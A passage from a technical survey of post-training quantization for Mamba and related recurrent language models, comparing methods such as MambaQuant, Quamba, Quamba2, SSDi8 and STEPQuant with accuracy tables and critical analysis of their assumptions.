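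The better fit also has a small drawback. The entries of a Hadamard matrix all have the same size, but those of $KH$ generally don't, so a spike in one channel that is too rare to affect the covariance spreads less evenly under $KH$ than under $H$.

Researchers have since used the same construction in transformers to compress the key vectors that attention stores for earlier tokens. *KV-COBRA* (Ha, Lee and Jeon, 2026) rotated each attention head's keys onto their principal directions, whose variances differed by up to a thousandfold, and then applied a Hadamard transform with fixed random signs, which brought the variances to the same order of magnitude. This worked only on keys without their position encoding, because the encoding makes the covariance depend on the token's position, and no fixed rotation fits every position. *OSCAR* (2026) also combines a covariance rotation with a Hadamard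 transform, but it derives the covariance from how attention uses the vectors, so that the rotation favours the directions that matter most to the output. MambaQuant's $K$, by contrast, depends only on the variances of the data.

### Smoothing before a run-time transform

Like SmoothQuant, MambaQuant divides channel $c$ by a factor $s_c$ before rounding and multiplies the factor back into the next weight matrix. It then applies a Hadamard transform. Xu and colleagues call the combination smooth-fused rotation.

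Unlike a rotation, smoothing changes the total variance. It divides each channel $i$ by a factor $s_i$, so the covariance $C_{ij}$ becomes $C_{ij}/(s_i s_j)$. This shrinks the large channels and their covariances with other channels. It can't remove the correlations, so the variances after the Hadamard transform are closer together but not equal.

In the earlier example with one channel at 100 and 1,023 at 1, a Hadamard transform with random signs allowed an 8-bit step of 0.05. Dividing the large channel by 10 before the transform reduces the step to about 0.03 and shrinks the error on the ordinary channels in proportion. The error on the large channel grows five- or sixfold, because the output projection multiplies that channel by 10 to undo the division. This is usually worthwhile, since the error is still under 0.1 on a value of 100.

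In a transformer, an engineer can usually hide the smoothing factors in the layer before. In Mamba the gated vector comes from a SiLU, which does not allow rescaling. Xu and colleagues replace the function with a version that takes the factor as a second input:

$$\text{S-SiLU}(v, s) = v\,\sigma(s\,v), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

Ordinary SiLU is $v\,\sigma(v)$. The modified version is $u\,\sigma(s_c u)$ for channel $c$. Dividing the gate projection's weights for that channel by $s_c$ changes the function's input from $v$ to $v/s_c$, so it returns $(v/s_c)\,\sigma(v)$, which is exactly $\mathrm{SiLU}(v)/s_c$. For $v = 2$ and $s_c = 10$, this is 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.176, a tenth of SiLU(2). Multiplying the output projection's weights for channel $c$ by $s_c$ cancels the scaling, so the block's output doesn't change apart from rounding.

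This requires storing 5,120 factors per block and doing one extra multiplication per channel per token. Dividing the gated vector by $s$ directly would take the same storage and arithmetic but, unlike the modified SiLU, would leave the gate projection's weights unchanged.

### Smoothing the memory

MambaQuant also rounds the memory $h$ just before the model multiplies it by $C_t$. Here it smooths along the state dimension, using one factor for each of the 16 slots, and all channels share these factors.

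Because the Mamba-1 scan allows any rescaling of its slots, this factor passes through without a modified function. For channel $c$ and slot $n$, dividing the whole update by $s_n$ gives

$$\frac{h_t[c,n]}{s_n} = e^{\Delta_t[c]\,A[c,n]}\;\frac{h_{t-1}[c,n]}{s_n} + \Delta_t[c]\;\frac{B_t[n]}{s_n}\;x_t[c].$$

Dividing the weights that produce $B_t[n]$ by $s_n$ and multiplying the weights that produce $C_t[n]$ by $s_n$ leaves the output unchanged. The decay stays the same because each slot's decay multiplies only that slot's contents. In a recurrence that mixes slots, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the decay matrix would also have to be multiplied by $s_j/s_i$.

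Xu and colleagues also subtract $\ln s_n$ from the exponent $\Delta_1[c]\,A[c,n]$ at the first token only, reasoning that the factor has to pass through the decay as well as through $B$. This divides the first decay by $s_n$. The first decay multiplies only the memory from before the text, so the step has no effect when that memory is zero, as it normally is. If the model starts from a stored memory in the original units, the step converts it to the new ones. If the stored memory is already in the new units, the step divides it a second time. Code that treats every call as a new first token would repeat this division at every token during generation, when the model processes one token per call. With a factor of 2, a decay of 0.9 would become 0.45.

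The Hadamard transform can't pass through the scan with the factors because Mamba-1's 16 slots have different decays, so it is applied to the memory after the update. Its inverse is merged into the weights that produce $C_t$.

For Mamba-2.8b, Xu and colleagues count 329,000 extra parameters (0.01%) and, for a 1,024-token text, 25.6 billion extra operations (0.91%). About 84% of the extra operations come from the transform along the state slots, which must run separately for each of the 5,120 channels. The paper gives no timings, and Quamba's output transform seems to take a far larger share of the time than of the operations.

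### Accuracy on images and language

The image scores below are accuracy on ImageNet. The language scores are averages over five multiple-choice tasks. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Bits | 16-bit | Plain rounding | SmoothQuant | QuaRot | MambaQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vim-T | W8A8 | 76.1 | 37.4 | 37.7 | 59.3 | 75.6 |
| Vim-T | W4A8 | 76.1 | 26.3 | 27.0 | 52.7 | 72.1 |
| Mamba-790m | W8A8 | 54.8 | 44.9 | 41.7 | 51.6 | 53.8 |
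| Mamba-790m | W4A8 | 54.8 | 35.4 | 39.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 |
| Mamba-2.8b | W8A8 | 62.2 | 58.4 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 62.1 |
| Mamba-2.8b | W4A8 | 62.2 | 54.8 | 54.9 | 58.5 | 58.5 |

With 8-bit weights, MambaQuant nearly matches the 16-bit models and clearly beats QuaRot on all three. With 4-bit weights, it beats QuaRot by 19.4 points on Vim-T but only ties it on Mamba-2.8b, where both lose 3.7 points. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles with 4-bit weights.

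Part of the contrast between images and language comes from how the step sizes were set. They were computed once from calibration data for images, but recomputed for each input for language. When the Quamba paper tested plain 8-bit rounding on Mamba-2.8B, recomputing the step sizes cut the loss from 17 points to 3.7, close to the 3.8 points in the table above, so the language models had less to recover. The output projection is also harder to quantize in the image models. One of its channels in the largest Vim model reached a variance of 8,855, compared with at most 12 anywhere in the last block of a comparable transformer.

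The calibration data overlaps with the test data. Xu and colleagues drew 128 calibration images from ImageNet's test set and took the language calibration text from HellaSwag, one of the five language tasks they tested on. This probably made little difference for language, since 8-bit Mamba-2.8b lost at most 0.6 points on any of the five tasks.

Multiple-choice accuracy can also miss some kinds of damage. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* compares two ways to quantize the Mamba output projection, one with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations and the other with 8 bits for both. Accuracy was the same, but the version with 4-bit weights produced longer outputs on all six benchmarks, up to 1.27 times as long on OSWorld.

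### What each rotation contributes

Xu and colleagues also added the parts one at a time to the fine-tuned Vim-T and Mamba-790m. "Merged sites" are where the rotation is built into the weights beforehand.

| Parts in use | Vim-T, W8A8 | Vim-T, W4A8 | Mamba-790m, W8A8 | Mamba-790m, W4A8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 32.4 | 25.0 | 44.2 | 35.4 |
| Hadamard at merged sites | 33.9 | 25.1 | 50.8 | 40.2 |
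| KLT and Hadamard at merged sites | 47.7 | 38.9 | 51.3 | 42.3 |
| The same, plus run-time Hadamard | 69.7 | 62.0 | 51.8 | 43.0 |
| The same, with smoothing before the run-time Hadamard | 77.8 | 73.7 | 53.3 | 45.8 |
| 16-bit model | 78.3 | 78.3 | 54.8 | 54.8 |

At 8 bits, adding the KLT to the merged Hadamard rotation gains 13.8 points on Vim-T and 0.5 on Mamba-790m. The larger gain on Vim-T suggests, by the covariance formula, that its channels are more strongly correlated or that their correlations happen to match the Hadamard signs. Smoothing gains 8.1 points on Vim-T and 1.5 on Mamba-790m. The largest single gain on Vim-T, 22 points, comes from a plain Hadamard transform at run time.

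The experiments don't test smoothing without the KLT. Vim-T ends up half a point below its 16-bit accuracy, so a version with plain Hadamard rotations at the merged sites and smoothing at run time might do nearly as well. The 13.8 points measure the KLT's contribution to a model that is still badly damaged elsewhere, and its contribution to the finished method may differ.

The half-point gain on Mamba-790m is too small to trust, because the score for plain 8-bit rounding of that model differs by more than that between the paper's main results (44.9%) and the ablation (44.2%). Other baselines also differ between tables. Mamba-2.8b with plain rounding scores 58.4% in one and 57.5% in another, and the fine-tuned Vim-S scores 68.8% and 72.8%. The smoothing ablation lists two 16-bit scores for Mamba-790m, 54.6% and 58.6%. Xu and colleagues give no error bars, so a reader can't tell how much of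 this is random variation rather than a change of setup or a typing error.

The QuaRot baseline also varies between research groups. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Mamba-2.8b loses 2.9 points with 8-bit QuaRot. The Quamba paper reports results for its own port of QuaRot on the same five tasks plus LAMBADA, and excluding LAMBADA from its averages gives a loss of about 0.2 points. The two groups may have placed the transforms at different sites. Either way, a good port of QuaRot removes most of MambaQuant's lead on this model.

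### Comparisons by other groups

Chiang and colleagues compare MambaQuant with their own method, Quamba2, on the five language tasks. With 8-bit weights, MambaQuant scores higher on both Mamba-1.4b (58.3% against 57.5%) and Mamba-2.8b (62.1% against 61.8%). With 4-bit weights, Quamba2 scores higher on both Mamba-1.4b (56.7% against 54.3%) and Mamba-2.8b (61.0% against 58.5%).

MambaQuant's scores here are identical to those in its original paper and look copied, so this isn't an independent test of the method. The setups also differ in MambaQuant's favour. Quamba2 fixes its step sizes in advance and rounds the embedding table and final output layer, which MambaQuant leaves in 16 bits. These differences could explain MambaQuant's small lead at 8 bits, and they make Quamba2's lead at 4 bits more convincing.

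*Q-MambaIR* (2025) comes closer to an independent test. It compares the methods on MambaIR, a Mamba model that restores images, including enlarging small ones. Neither original paper covers that task, so the scores must come from new runs. They are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, where higher means closer to the true image. When doubling image size with 8-bit weights and activations, MambaQuant lost 0.02 to 0.12 decibels across five test sets, and Quamba lost 0.05 to 0.29. Quamba2 scored almost the same as Quamba. The ranking supports Xu and colleagues, though all the differences are small. With 4-bit weights and activations, MambaQuant scored only 19.37 decibels on one of the test sets, Set5, compared with 38.60 for the full-precision model.

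Results on Mamba-2 are mixed on how unequal the channel variances remain after a plain Hadamard transform. *FastMamba* (2025), a hardware accelerator paper, reports that the transform spread outliers evenly in the weights and activations of Mamba2-130M's linear layers, and that it beat plain rounding and SmoothQuant on perplexity and accuracy. This is consistent with the variance analysis, because a model with weakly correlated channels should respond well to a Hadamard transform, and the comparison doesn't include a KLT.

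In larger Mamba-2 models, the Hadamard transform left a clear gap between the quantized and 16-bit models. For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, *SSDi8* reports a WikiText-2 perplexity of 9.06 at 16 bits, 11.42 at W8A8 with a plain Hadamard transform, and 9.32 with Quamba2. Quamba2 closes most of the gap without a KLT by keeping the Hadamard transform and giving groups of channels and state slots their own step sizes. Much of the error left by the plain transform therefore probably came from the tensors that enter the scan, not from unequal variances at the output projection.

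## Quantizing the inputs and the recurrent state of the scan

Rounding the scan input $x$ hurts the model more than the size of its values suggests. In Mamba-1 these values stay below 10, while the scan output reaches 100 or more. In the Quamba paper, Chiang and colleagues quantized the rest of the model with their own method and compared LAMBADA accuracy for several ways of storing $x$.

| How the model stores $x$ | 130m | 370m | 1.4b | 2.8b |
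|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 41.24% | 51.81% | 63.82% | 67.51% |
| 8 bits, fixed step from the calibration maximum | 34.10% | 45.78% | 44.89% | 55.71% |
| 8 bits, step recomputed for each input | 40.38% | 51.45% | 62.55% | 66.62% |
| 8 bits, fixed step, largest values clipped | 40.61% | 50.37% | 60.43% | 65.67% |
| The same, with separate limits for positive and negative values | 40.73% | 50.46% | 63.09% | 66.76% |
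| 8 bits, nearest power of two | 40.31% | 51.80% | 63.57% | 67.51% |

The first row seems to leave only $x$ in 16 bits, because the fully 16-bit 2.8b model scores 69.1%. Storing $x$ with a plain fixed step therefore lowers the score by 6 to 19 points alone.

### How an error in the scan input spreads

In Mamba-1 the scan writes $x$ to memory, and learned maps compute $B$, $C$ and $\Delta$ from $x$. If rounding changes one channel's value at one token, the scan writes a slightly wrong value to that channel's 16 memory slots. The error also passes through the maps and changes how strongly the scan writes and reads every other channel, and how fast each one decays.

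A rounding error in $C$ affects only the output at that token, because the next token brings a new $C$. An error in what is written to the state persists until it decays. An error in $\Delta$ multiplies the whole state by the wrong factor, so its effect grows with the magnitude of the state. Suppose a state entry is 10, with $A = -1$, $B = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.01$. If rounding makes $\Delta$ 1% too large, decay removes an extra 0.001 from the entry. An error of 0.04 in $x$, about the most that 8-bit rounding causes when the largest magnitude is 10, changes the entry by only 0.0004.

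Chiang and colleagues conjecture that $x$ is sensitive because $B$, $C$ and $\Delta$ depend on it, but that can't be the whole explanation. They report in the Quamba2 paper that $x$ is also sensitive in Mamba-2, where rounding $x$ leaves all three unchanged because the block computes them from its input $u$.

The power-of-two row in the table suggests another cause, which is that a uniform grid rounds small values to zero. The nearest power of two can be a third away from the true value, but the three larger models scored almost the same as with $x$ in 16 bits, so the scan evidently tolerates relative errors that large. A uniform grid rounds everything below half a step to zero. If the largest value is 10, the 8-bit step is 0.079, and a channel that stays at 0.03 is rounded to zero at every token.

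Power-of-two rounding needs special hardware and software to be fast, so Chiang and colleagues didn't adopt it. They also kept the grid symmetric around zero, although SiLU never outputs less than about −0.28. With a step of 0.079, all the negative values of $x$ round to at most four of the 128 negative levels. A grid from −0.28 to 10 would halve the step, but fewer software libraries support it.

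### Quamba's error bound

Chiang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far errors in $x$ can push the memory. They model the scan as

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B x_t,$$

where $A_t$ already contains the decay and $B$ the step $\Delta$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest rounding error in $x_t$ and $b$ the largest factor by which $B$ can stretch a vector. They assume that $A_t$ stretches a vector by at most $a\,e^{t-T}$, where $a$ is below 1 and $T$ is the last token. The error $e_T$ in the final memory then satisfies

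$$\lVert e_T \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon b}{1-a}.$$

In the proof, subtracting the exact recurrence from the rounded one gives the state error $e_t = A_t e_{t-1} + B\,\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is the rounding error at token $t$. Each token adds at most $\varepsilon b$ and multiplies the earlier error by at most $a < 1$, so the total is at most $\varepsilon b\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots)$.

The assumption about $A_t$ doesn't describe Mamba. Five tokens before the end of the text, it requires every decay factor to be below $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, which would erase almost everything the state held from earlier tokens. But a Mamba slot can keep 99.9% of its contents per token. Chiang and colleagues based the assumption on a plot from Mamba-130m that shows products of many consecutive decay matrices, and such products shrink with distance even when each matrix is close to 1. The final bound holds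 without the assumption, because the same series gives the same result if $A_t$ never stretches a vector by more than $a$.

The proof also assumes that $B$ is fixed and that rounding doesn't change $A_t$. Neither holds in Mamba-1, where the error follows

$$e_t = \hat{A}_t e_{t-1} + (\hat{A}_t - A_t)\,h_{t-1} + (\hat{B}_t \hat{x}_t - B_t x_t),$$

with hats for the values that the rounded model computes. The middle term grows with the memory itself, and $\varepsilon b/(1-a)$ doesn't limit it. The bound fits Mamba-2 better. Rounding $x$ there leaves $A_t$ and $B_t$ alone, and a $B_t$ that changes with the text does no harm if $b$ is its largest size. The bound still leaves out the errors from rounding $B$, $C$ and $\Delta$, which Quamba also stores in 8 bits.

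For a slow slot with a decay of 0.999, the factor $1/(1-a)$ in the bound is 1,000, but $b$ contains the factor $\Delta$, which is about 0.001 when $A = -1$. The two offset each other, so a constant error $\varepsilon$ in $x$ shifts the memory by about $\varepsilon$ when the write strength is 1. If the errors have random signs instead, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only about 2% of $\varepsilon$. Long memory therefore makes one-sided errors much more harmful than random ones, and a small channel that rounds to zero at every token produces one-sided errors.

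### Clipping the scan input

Quamba reduces the step by ignoring the very largest values. Chiang and colleagues compute it from the 99.999th percentile of $|x|$ on the calibration text instead of the maximum:

$$s_x = \frac{\text{99.999th percentile of } |x|}{127}.$$

Only one value in 100,000 lies above this limit, or about one every 20 tokens in a block with 5,120 inner channels. The quantizer's clamp reduces these values to the limit, so the method adds no computation at run time.

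The best clipping percentile depends on model size. In Mamba-130m, LAMBADA accuracy rose steadily from 10.8% at the 99th percentile to 40.6% at the 99.999th. In the 2.8b model, it was 58.9% at the 99th, peaked at 66.5% at the 99.9th and fell to 65.5% at the 99.999th. Chiang and colleagues conclude that larger models have more outliers, but they used one percentile for all sizes in their main results. Quamba-O, a variant that chooses clipping limits with an existing optimization algorithm, improved on those results by 1 point in the 2.8b model, to 66.9%, and by 2.2 points in the 1.4b model, to 63.8%.

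Clipping discards the size of an outlier, so Chen and Hemani (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, propose Quamba-SE, a quantizer that keeps a rough version of it. It uses Quamba's stored step for ordinary values, a quarter of that step for small values and four times that step for outliers. A flag marks small values and outliers. One of their eight bits tells the two apart, and six hold the number. Ordinary values already use all eight bits, so the flag seems to need a ninth. If the six bits exclude the sign, the outlier range reaches 63 × 4 = 252 ordinary steps, about twice Quamba's clipping limit, and larger values still clip.

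Chen and Hemani simulated the design in software on Mamba-130m, the smallest model. Average accuracy over six tasks rose by 0.22, 0.59 and 0.83 points in three calibration settings. Each gain is smaller than the 1.04-point range of plain Quamba's scores across the same settings (42.82% to 43.86%). On WinoGrande, Quamba-SE scored 53.41% in one setting, above the 16-bit model's 52.00%, which also suggests noise of a point or more. Chen and Hemani didn't test the fine and coarse steps separately, but the power-of-two result suggests that the fine step for small values would matter more than the coarse one.

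### Sixteen step sizes for the scan input

Clipping worked much less well in Mamba-2. With Quamba's method, Mamba2-8B scored 54.0% on LAMBADA, compared with 70.9% in 16 bits. Quamba2 replaces clipping with a method called sort-and-cluster, which relies on the finding that the same channels stay large across texts. An engineer prepares the model as follows:

1. Run calibration text through the model and record the largest absolute value of $x$ in each channel.
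2. Sort the channels by these maxima and cluster the heads with similar ranges into four groups.
3. Within each group of heads, cluster the channels into four groups by size.
4. Compute one step size for each of the 16 groups.
5. Reorder the weights so that the channels of a group sit next to each other.

The reordering applies to the input projection, the convolution, the normalization scales and the output projection. It adds no work at run time, because the channels can be relabelled in every operation in the block.

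The scan sums the slots of one channel and never mixes channels, so a channel's step size multiplies its whole output and can be factored out of the sum. Separate step sizes are more awkward before a projection, which sums different channels. Suppose four groups of channels have maxima of 10, 3, 1 and 0.3, which give 8-bit steps of 0.079, 0.024, 0.008 and 0.0024. The channel that stays at 0.03 spans about 13 steps if it belongs to the last group, whereas a single step size rounded it to zero.

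Quamba2 also gives each group of 128 numbers in $B$ and $C$ its own step size, so a group with a small range no longer uses a step size chosen for the group with the largest range.

Together the two changes raised the LAMBADA accuracy of the W4A8 Mamba2-8B from 55.1% to 68.8%. With only one of them, Chiang and colleagues reached 60.7%. The second change added more than the first, which suggests that either source of error alone is enough to spoil many answers. The new method hardly matters for Mamba-1, where Quamba2 beat Quamba by only 0.2 points on the 2.8b model.

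The remaining damage is larger on MMLU, a harder test with multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The 16-bit Mamba2-8B scores 47.0%. With 4-bit weights, it scores 45.3% with 16-bit activations and 41.2% with 8-bit activations. On LAMBADA, the same change in activations lowers the score by only 1.8 points.

Chiang and colleagues then put 14 of the 56 blocks back into 16-bit activations. MMLU accuracy was 42.1% with the last 14 blocks, 43.1% with the first 14, and 44.0% with 14 chosen by a search. In Mamba-1, the largest scan outputs occur in late layers. If Mamba-2 follows the same pattern, the blocks with the largest values are not the most sensitive to quantization, perhaps because errors in early blocks pass through more of the model.

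### Keeping the whole scan in 8 bits

Quamba2 quantizes the scan's inputs but converts the intermediate results back to 16-bit floating point. *SSDi8* describes a way to keep most of them in 8 bits in Mamba-2, whose fast algorithm processes text in chunks and passes the recurrent state from each chunk to the next.

For one channel $c$ and slot $n$, a chunk adds this amount to the memory:

$$\sum_{t} x_t[c]\,\big(\lambda_t\,B_t[n]\big),$$

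where $\lambda_t$ combines the step $\Delta$ with the decay between token $t$ and the end of the chunk. The original algorithm multiplies $\lambda_t$ into $B$. Even if $B$ is an 8-bit integer, the product with $\lambda_t$ is a floating-point number, so the large matrix multiplication that follows runs in floating point as well. SSDi8 moves the factor and computes

$$\sum_{t} \big(\lambda_t\,x_t[c]\big)\,B_t[n].$$

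The sum is the same, and now the GPU can multiply two integer tables. It can also round $B$ once and reuse the rounded version in other steps.

The values of the scaled copy $\lambda_t x_t$ grow exponentially towards the end of each chunk, so the last few tokens set the quantization step and the early tokens mostly round to zero. This loses little, because the early tokens have decayed by the end of the chunk and would have added little to the memory. The paper includes a proof that, under mild conditions, the error from rounding $\lambda_t x_t$ is smaller than the error from rounding $x$ first and multiplying by $\lambda_t$ afterwards.

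*SSDi8* gives each inner channel its own step for the scaled input and for the memory. All of a channel's slots share one step because the next operation adds the slots together. Finally, the method applies a correction at the output projection by measuring each output channel's average error on calibration text and removing 15% of it. This correction raised LAMBADA accuracy on the 2.7-billion-parameter model only from 67.2% to 67.4%.

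The table gives average accuracy over six tasks.

| Model | Bits | 16-bit | Quamba | Quamba2 | SSDi8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2-1.3B | W8A8 | 59.5% | 55.2% | 58.3% | 59.1% |
| Mamba2-1.3B | W4A8 | 59.5% | not supported | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Mamba2-2.7B | W8A8 | 63.8% | 56.5% | 62.5% | 63.2% |
| Mamba2-2.7B | W4A8 | 63.8% | not supported | 62.1% | 62.7% |
| Mamba2-8B | W8A8 | 70.7% | 64.8% | 69.8% | 70.2% |
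| Mamba2-8B | W4A8 | 70.7% | not supported | 69.1% | 69.6% |

The Quamba and Quamba2 scores exactly match those in the Quamba2 paper, so they look copied rather than measured again. SSDi8 leads consistently across sizes, by 0.4 to 1.1 points, and also has the lower perplexity. On the 8B model with 8-bit weights, WikiText-2 perplexity is 7.49 with SSDi8, 7.79 with Quamba2 and 7.25 in 16 bits.

Rounding inside the scan does little harm by itself. In the 2.7B model with 4-bit weights, perplexity rose from 9.34 with the scan in 16 bits to 9.43 with all of SSDi8's rounding, and the scan took 24% less time. The unquantized model has a perplexity of 9.06, so most of the increase came from outside the scan. Rounding the scans also did little harm in Nemotron-H-8B-Reasoning, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention. With only its scans in 8 bits, average accuracy fell from 73.1% to 73.0% and perplexity rose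 from 8.42 to 8.65. The scans ran about twice as fast, but the model as a whole took only 10% less time.

### Where the large values in the memory come from

MambaQuant (Xu et al.) attributes the uneven channels of the memory $h$ to the scan's repeated multiplication by the same parameters. That multiplication can't enlarge a value, because $\Delta$ is positive and $A$ is negative, which puts the decay $e^{\Delta A}$ between 0 and 1. A slot that receives no new input can only shrink, so large values have to build up through addition.

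Suppose the write strength $B$ and the input $x$ stay constant. The slot's contents settle where each token adds exactly as much as the decay removes:

$$h^* = e^{-\Delta|A|}\,h^* + \Delta B x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h^* = \frac{\Delta B x}{1-e^{-\Delta|A|}}.$$

When $\Delta|A|$ is small, the denominator is close to $\Delta|A|$, so $h^*$ is close to $Bx/|A|$. The table shows $h^*$ for $Bx = 1$ at the two ends of the range of Mamba-1's initial values for $A$.

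| $\Delta$ | $A = -1$ | $A = -16$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.063 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.00 |

At $\Delta = 0.01$ and $A = -1$, one token adds 0.01 to the slot, which ends up at about 1.0, a hundred times as much. For small $\Delta$, the end value barely depends on $\Delta$, because a slower decay comes with proportionally weaker writes. At large $\Delta$, the end value does depend on $\Delta$, because Mamba writes with $\Delta B$, a simplification of the exact formula for a continuous system. The exact formula would give end values of 1 and 0.0625 in every row.

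Accumulation alone only partly explains how an input of 10 becomes an output above 100. With $\Delta = 0.01$, $A$ at its starting values, and $B$ and $C$ equal to 1 in all 16 slots, the sum over slots is about 3.5 times the input, or 35. The rest would have to come from larger values of $B$ and $C$, a large $\Delta$, or training that moved $A$ closer to zero.

Accumulation can also turn an ordinary channel into an outlier channel. Take two channels with $A = -1$, $B = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, one with a constant input of 1 and the other with an input that jumps randomly between 1 and −1. Both inputs have the same maximum, so a calibration table of $x$ lists the same value for both. The memory of the constant-input channel settles at 1.0. The random inputs mostly cancel, so the other channel's memory typically stays around 0.07 in magnitude, about a fourteenth as large. SiLU makes this kind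 of buildup more likely because the large values of $x$ are always positive and can't cancel one another unless $B$ changes sign.

Xu and colleagues are therefore right that the scan can make channels less even, but this happens because the scan repeatedly adds steady inputs. The decay sets how many past tokens count. If one input channel is ten times larger than another, with the same decays and the same pattern over time, its memory is also exactly ten times larger, so the scan doesn't increase the ratio between them.

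### Separate scales for slots and channels

The same formula predicts that state slots in Mamba-1 differ in magnitude. With $\Delta = 0.01$ and equal writes, the value in the slot with $A = -1$ is about fifteen times as large as the value in the slot with $A = -16$. If both slots share a step size set by the larger value, the smaller value spans about nine steps at 8 bits and rounds to zero at 4 bits.

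If the channels have similar values of $A$, the memory $Bx/|A|$ is roughly a product of one factor for the slot and one for the channel, so scaling each axis separately should remove most of the unevenness. *Q-Mamba* (Tianqi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes theoretically what causes outliers in the memory, then introduces Decoupled Scale Quantization, which uses separate scales for the state dimension and the channels. In Mamba-2 all slots of a head share one decay, so differences between slots have to come from how strongly $B$ writes to each.

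Q-Mamba also adjusts the quantized model block by block to preserve its selectivity. Rounding inside a recurrence would normally prevent this step from using fast parallel algorithms, so Tianqi and colleagues simulate the rounding in a way that still allows them. For Mamba2-2.7B with 8-bit weights and activations and a 4-bit recurrent state, they report half the memory use and an average accuracy loss of 2.13% on zero-shot tasks.

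The size of the recurrent state matters most when a server handles many texts at once, because each text needs its own copy. In Mamba2-8B, one copy holds 58.7 million numbers, or 117 MB in 16 bits. Copies for 128 texts take 15 GB, while the model's 4-bit weights take 4 GB. Quamba2 stores the copies in 8 bits. It reuses its 16 groups of channels and gives each group a separate step size in every slot, for a total of 2,048 step sizes per block.

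Chiang and colleagues conclude that the memory is redundant enough to be stored in 8 bits if done carefully. Their tests on generated answers support this only weakly. On SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, the 16-bit model scored 51.9 and the version with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations scored 50.7. The two versions with an 8-bit memory scored 45.9 and 43.6. Those two versions also round the other activations, so the scores don't show how much of the loss came from the memory.

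### Errors that last as long as the memory

*STEPQuant* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Q-Mamba's scales on a different recurrence, the Gated DeltaNet layers that Qwen3.8-27B combines with attention. Gated DeltaNet is a version of DeltaNet that also decays each head's whole memory at each token. This memory is a matrix with rows for keys, which select what to read, and columns for the stored values.

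The recurrent state has outliers along both axes. The largest row was 10.3 times the median row and the largest column 19.4 times the median column, and the same rows and columns stayed large over 2,048 generated tokens. Heads with longer half-lives also accumulated larger errors, with a rank correlation of about 0.80 over 2,304 heads.

STEPQuant gives more bits to heads with large, long-lasting errors, and keeps 1.39% of Qwen's heads in 16 bits. It scales the rows and columns separately, with a finer grid for the rows that affect the output most. The table gives average accuracy on three long reasoning tasks for Qwen3.8-27B.

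| How the model stores its memory | Nominal 6 bits | Nominal 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform rounding | 38.63% | 3.97% |
| Q-Mamba's scales | 75.95% | 7.64% |
| Q-Mamba's scales with STEPQuant's bit allocation | 82.28% | 0.00% |
| STEPQuant's scales with equal bits for all heads | 80.19% | 73.95% |
| STEPQuant | 84.51% | 84.72% |
| 32 bits | 84.61% | 84.61% |

STEPQuant uses somewhat more than its nominal budget, at 6.36 and 4.62 bits per number. Q-Mamba's scales recover most of the loss at 6 bits but almost none at 4, which is hard to reconcile with the small loss that Tianqi and colleagues report for a 4-bit memory. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Yao and colleagues adapted only the scales, without the block-by-block adjustment, and applied them to a recurrence that Q-Mamba wasn't designed for. Their tasks also allow answers of up to 65,536 tokens, far longer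 than those in typical zero-shot tests.

Uniform 8-bit rounding of Qwen's memory lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points on six tasks with short answers and by 8.7 points on seven with long answers. STEPQuant at 6 bits lost at most a quarter of a point on either set.

### Updates too small to register

Rounding to the nearest level causes some of the damage over long answers. The slot with $A = -1$ and $\Delta = 0.01$ should settle at 1.0, but it stops at 0.61 if it is stored after every token with a step of 1/127. Near the start, each token adds about 0.01, which is more than a step, so the stored value rises. The net change per token shrinks as the value approaches 1.0, and at 0.61 it is less than half a step, so rounding returns the slot to the same number at every later token. The slot stays 39% too low, even though each rounding error is at most 0.4% of its range. With BF16, a 16-bit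 format with seven bits after the leading digit, the slot still stops at about 0.81.

Khilar (2026), in *Low-Discrepancy Dither for Quantized Recurrent State Caches*, calls this write erasure and compares round-to-nearest with two rules that avoid it. Stochastic rounding rounds up with a probability equal to the fraction left over, so a value 0.3 of the way to the next level goes up 30% of the time. The Weyl dither replaces the random number with the fractional parts of multiples of the golden ratio (0.618, 0.236, 0.854 and so on). It rounds up when the number is at least 1 minus the fraction, which is 0.7 in this example. The third, sixth and eighth numbers meet this threshold, so the dither rounds up exactly three times in the first ten writes.

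If a slot with perfect memory should rise by 0.3 of a step at each of 100 tokens, round-to-nearest leaves it 30 steps too low. Stochastic rounding is typically off by about 4.6 steps, and the Weyl dither's error grows only logarithmically with the number of tokens. Real slots decay, so Khilar uses this analysis to predict which rule does better but not by how much.

In the five models Khilar measured, 13% to 23% of slots needed at least 100 tokens to forget most of a disturbance, and up to 5% needed 1,000. These slow slots account for most of the difference between the rules. Using the Weyl dither on only the quarter of slots with the longest memory kept 75% to 87% of its advantage over stochastic rounding.

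Khilar processed each prompt in full precision, then rounded only the memory, and measured how far the next-token predictions moved from those of the full-precision model. The table shows this distance, as KL divergence times 1,000, for memory rounded to 8 bits. Granite 4.0-H models are IBM hybrids of Mamba-2 and attention.

| Model | Round-to-nearest | Stochastic rounding | Weyl dither |
|---|---|---|---|
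| Mamba-1 130M | 1.73 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Mamba-1 370M | 1.75 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Mamba-2 130M | 26.9 | 4.15 | 2.83 |
| Granite 4.0-H 350M | 7.69 | 22.7 | 16.3 |
| Granite 4.0-H 1B | 3.12 | 5.55 | 3.94 |

The Weyl dither beat stochastic rounding in all five models and both of the other number formats that Khilar tried. The median improvement was 31%, equivalent to about a quarter of a bit per stored number. Khilar found no detectable difference in the quality of text generated with the two methods.

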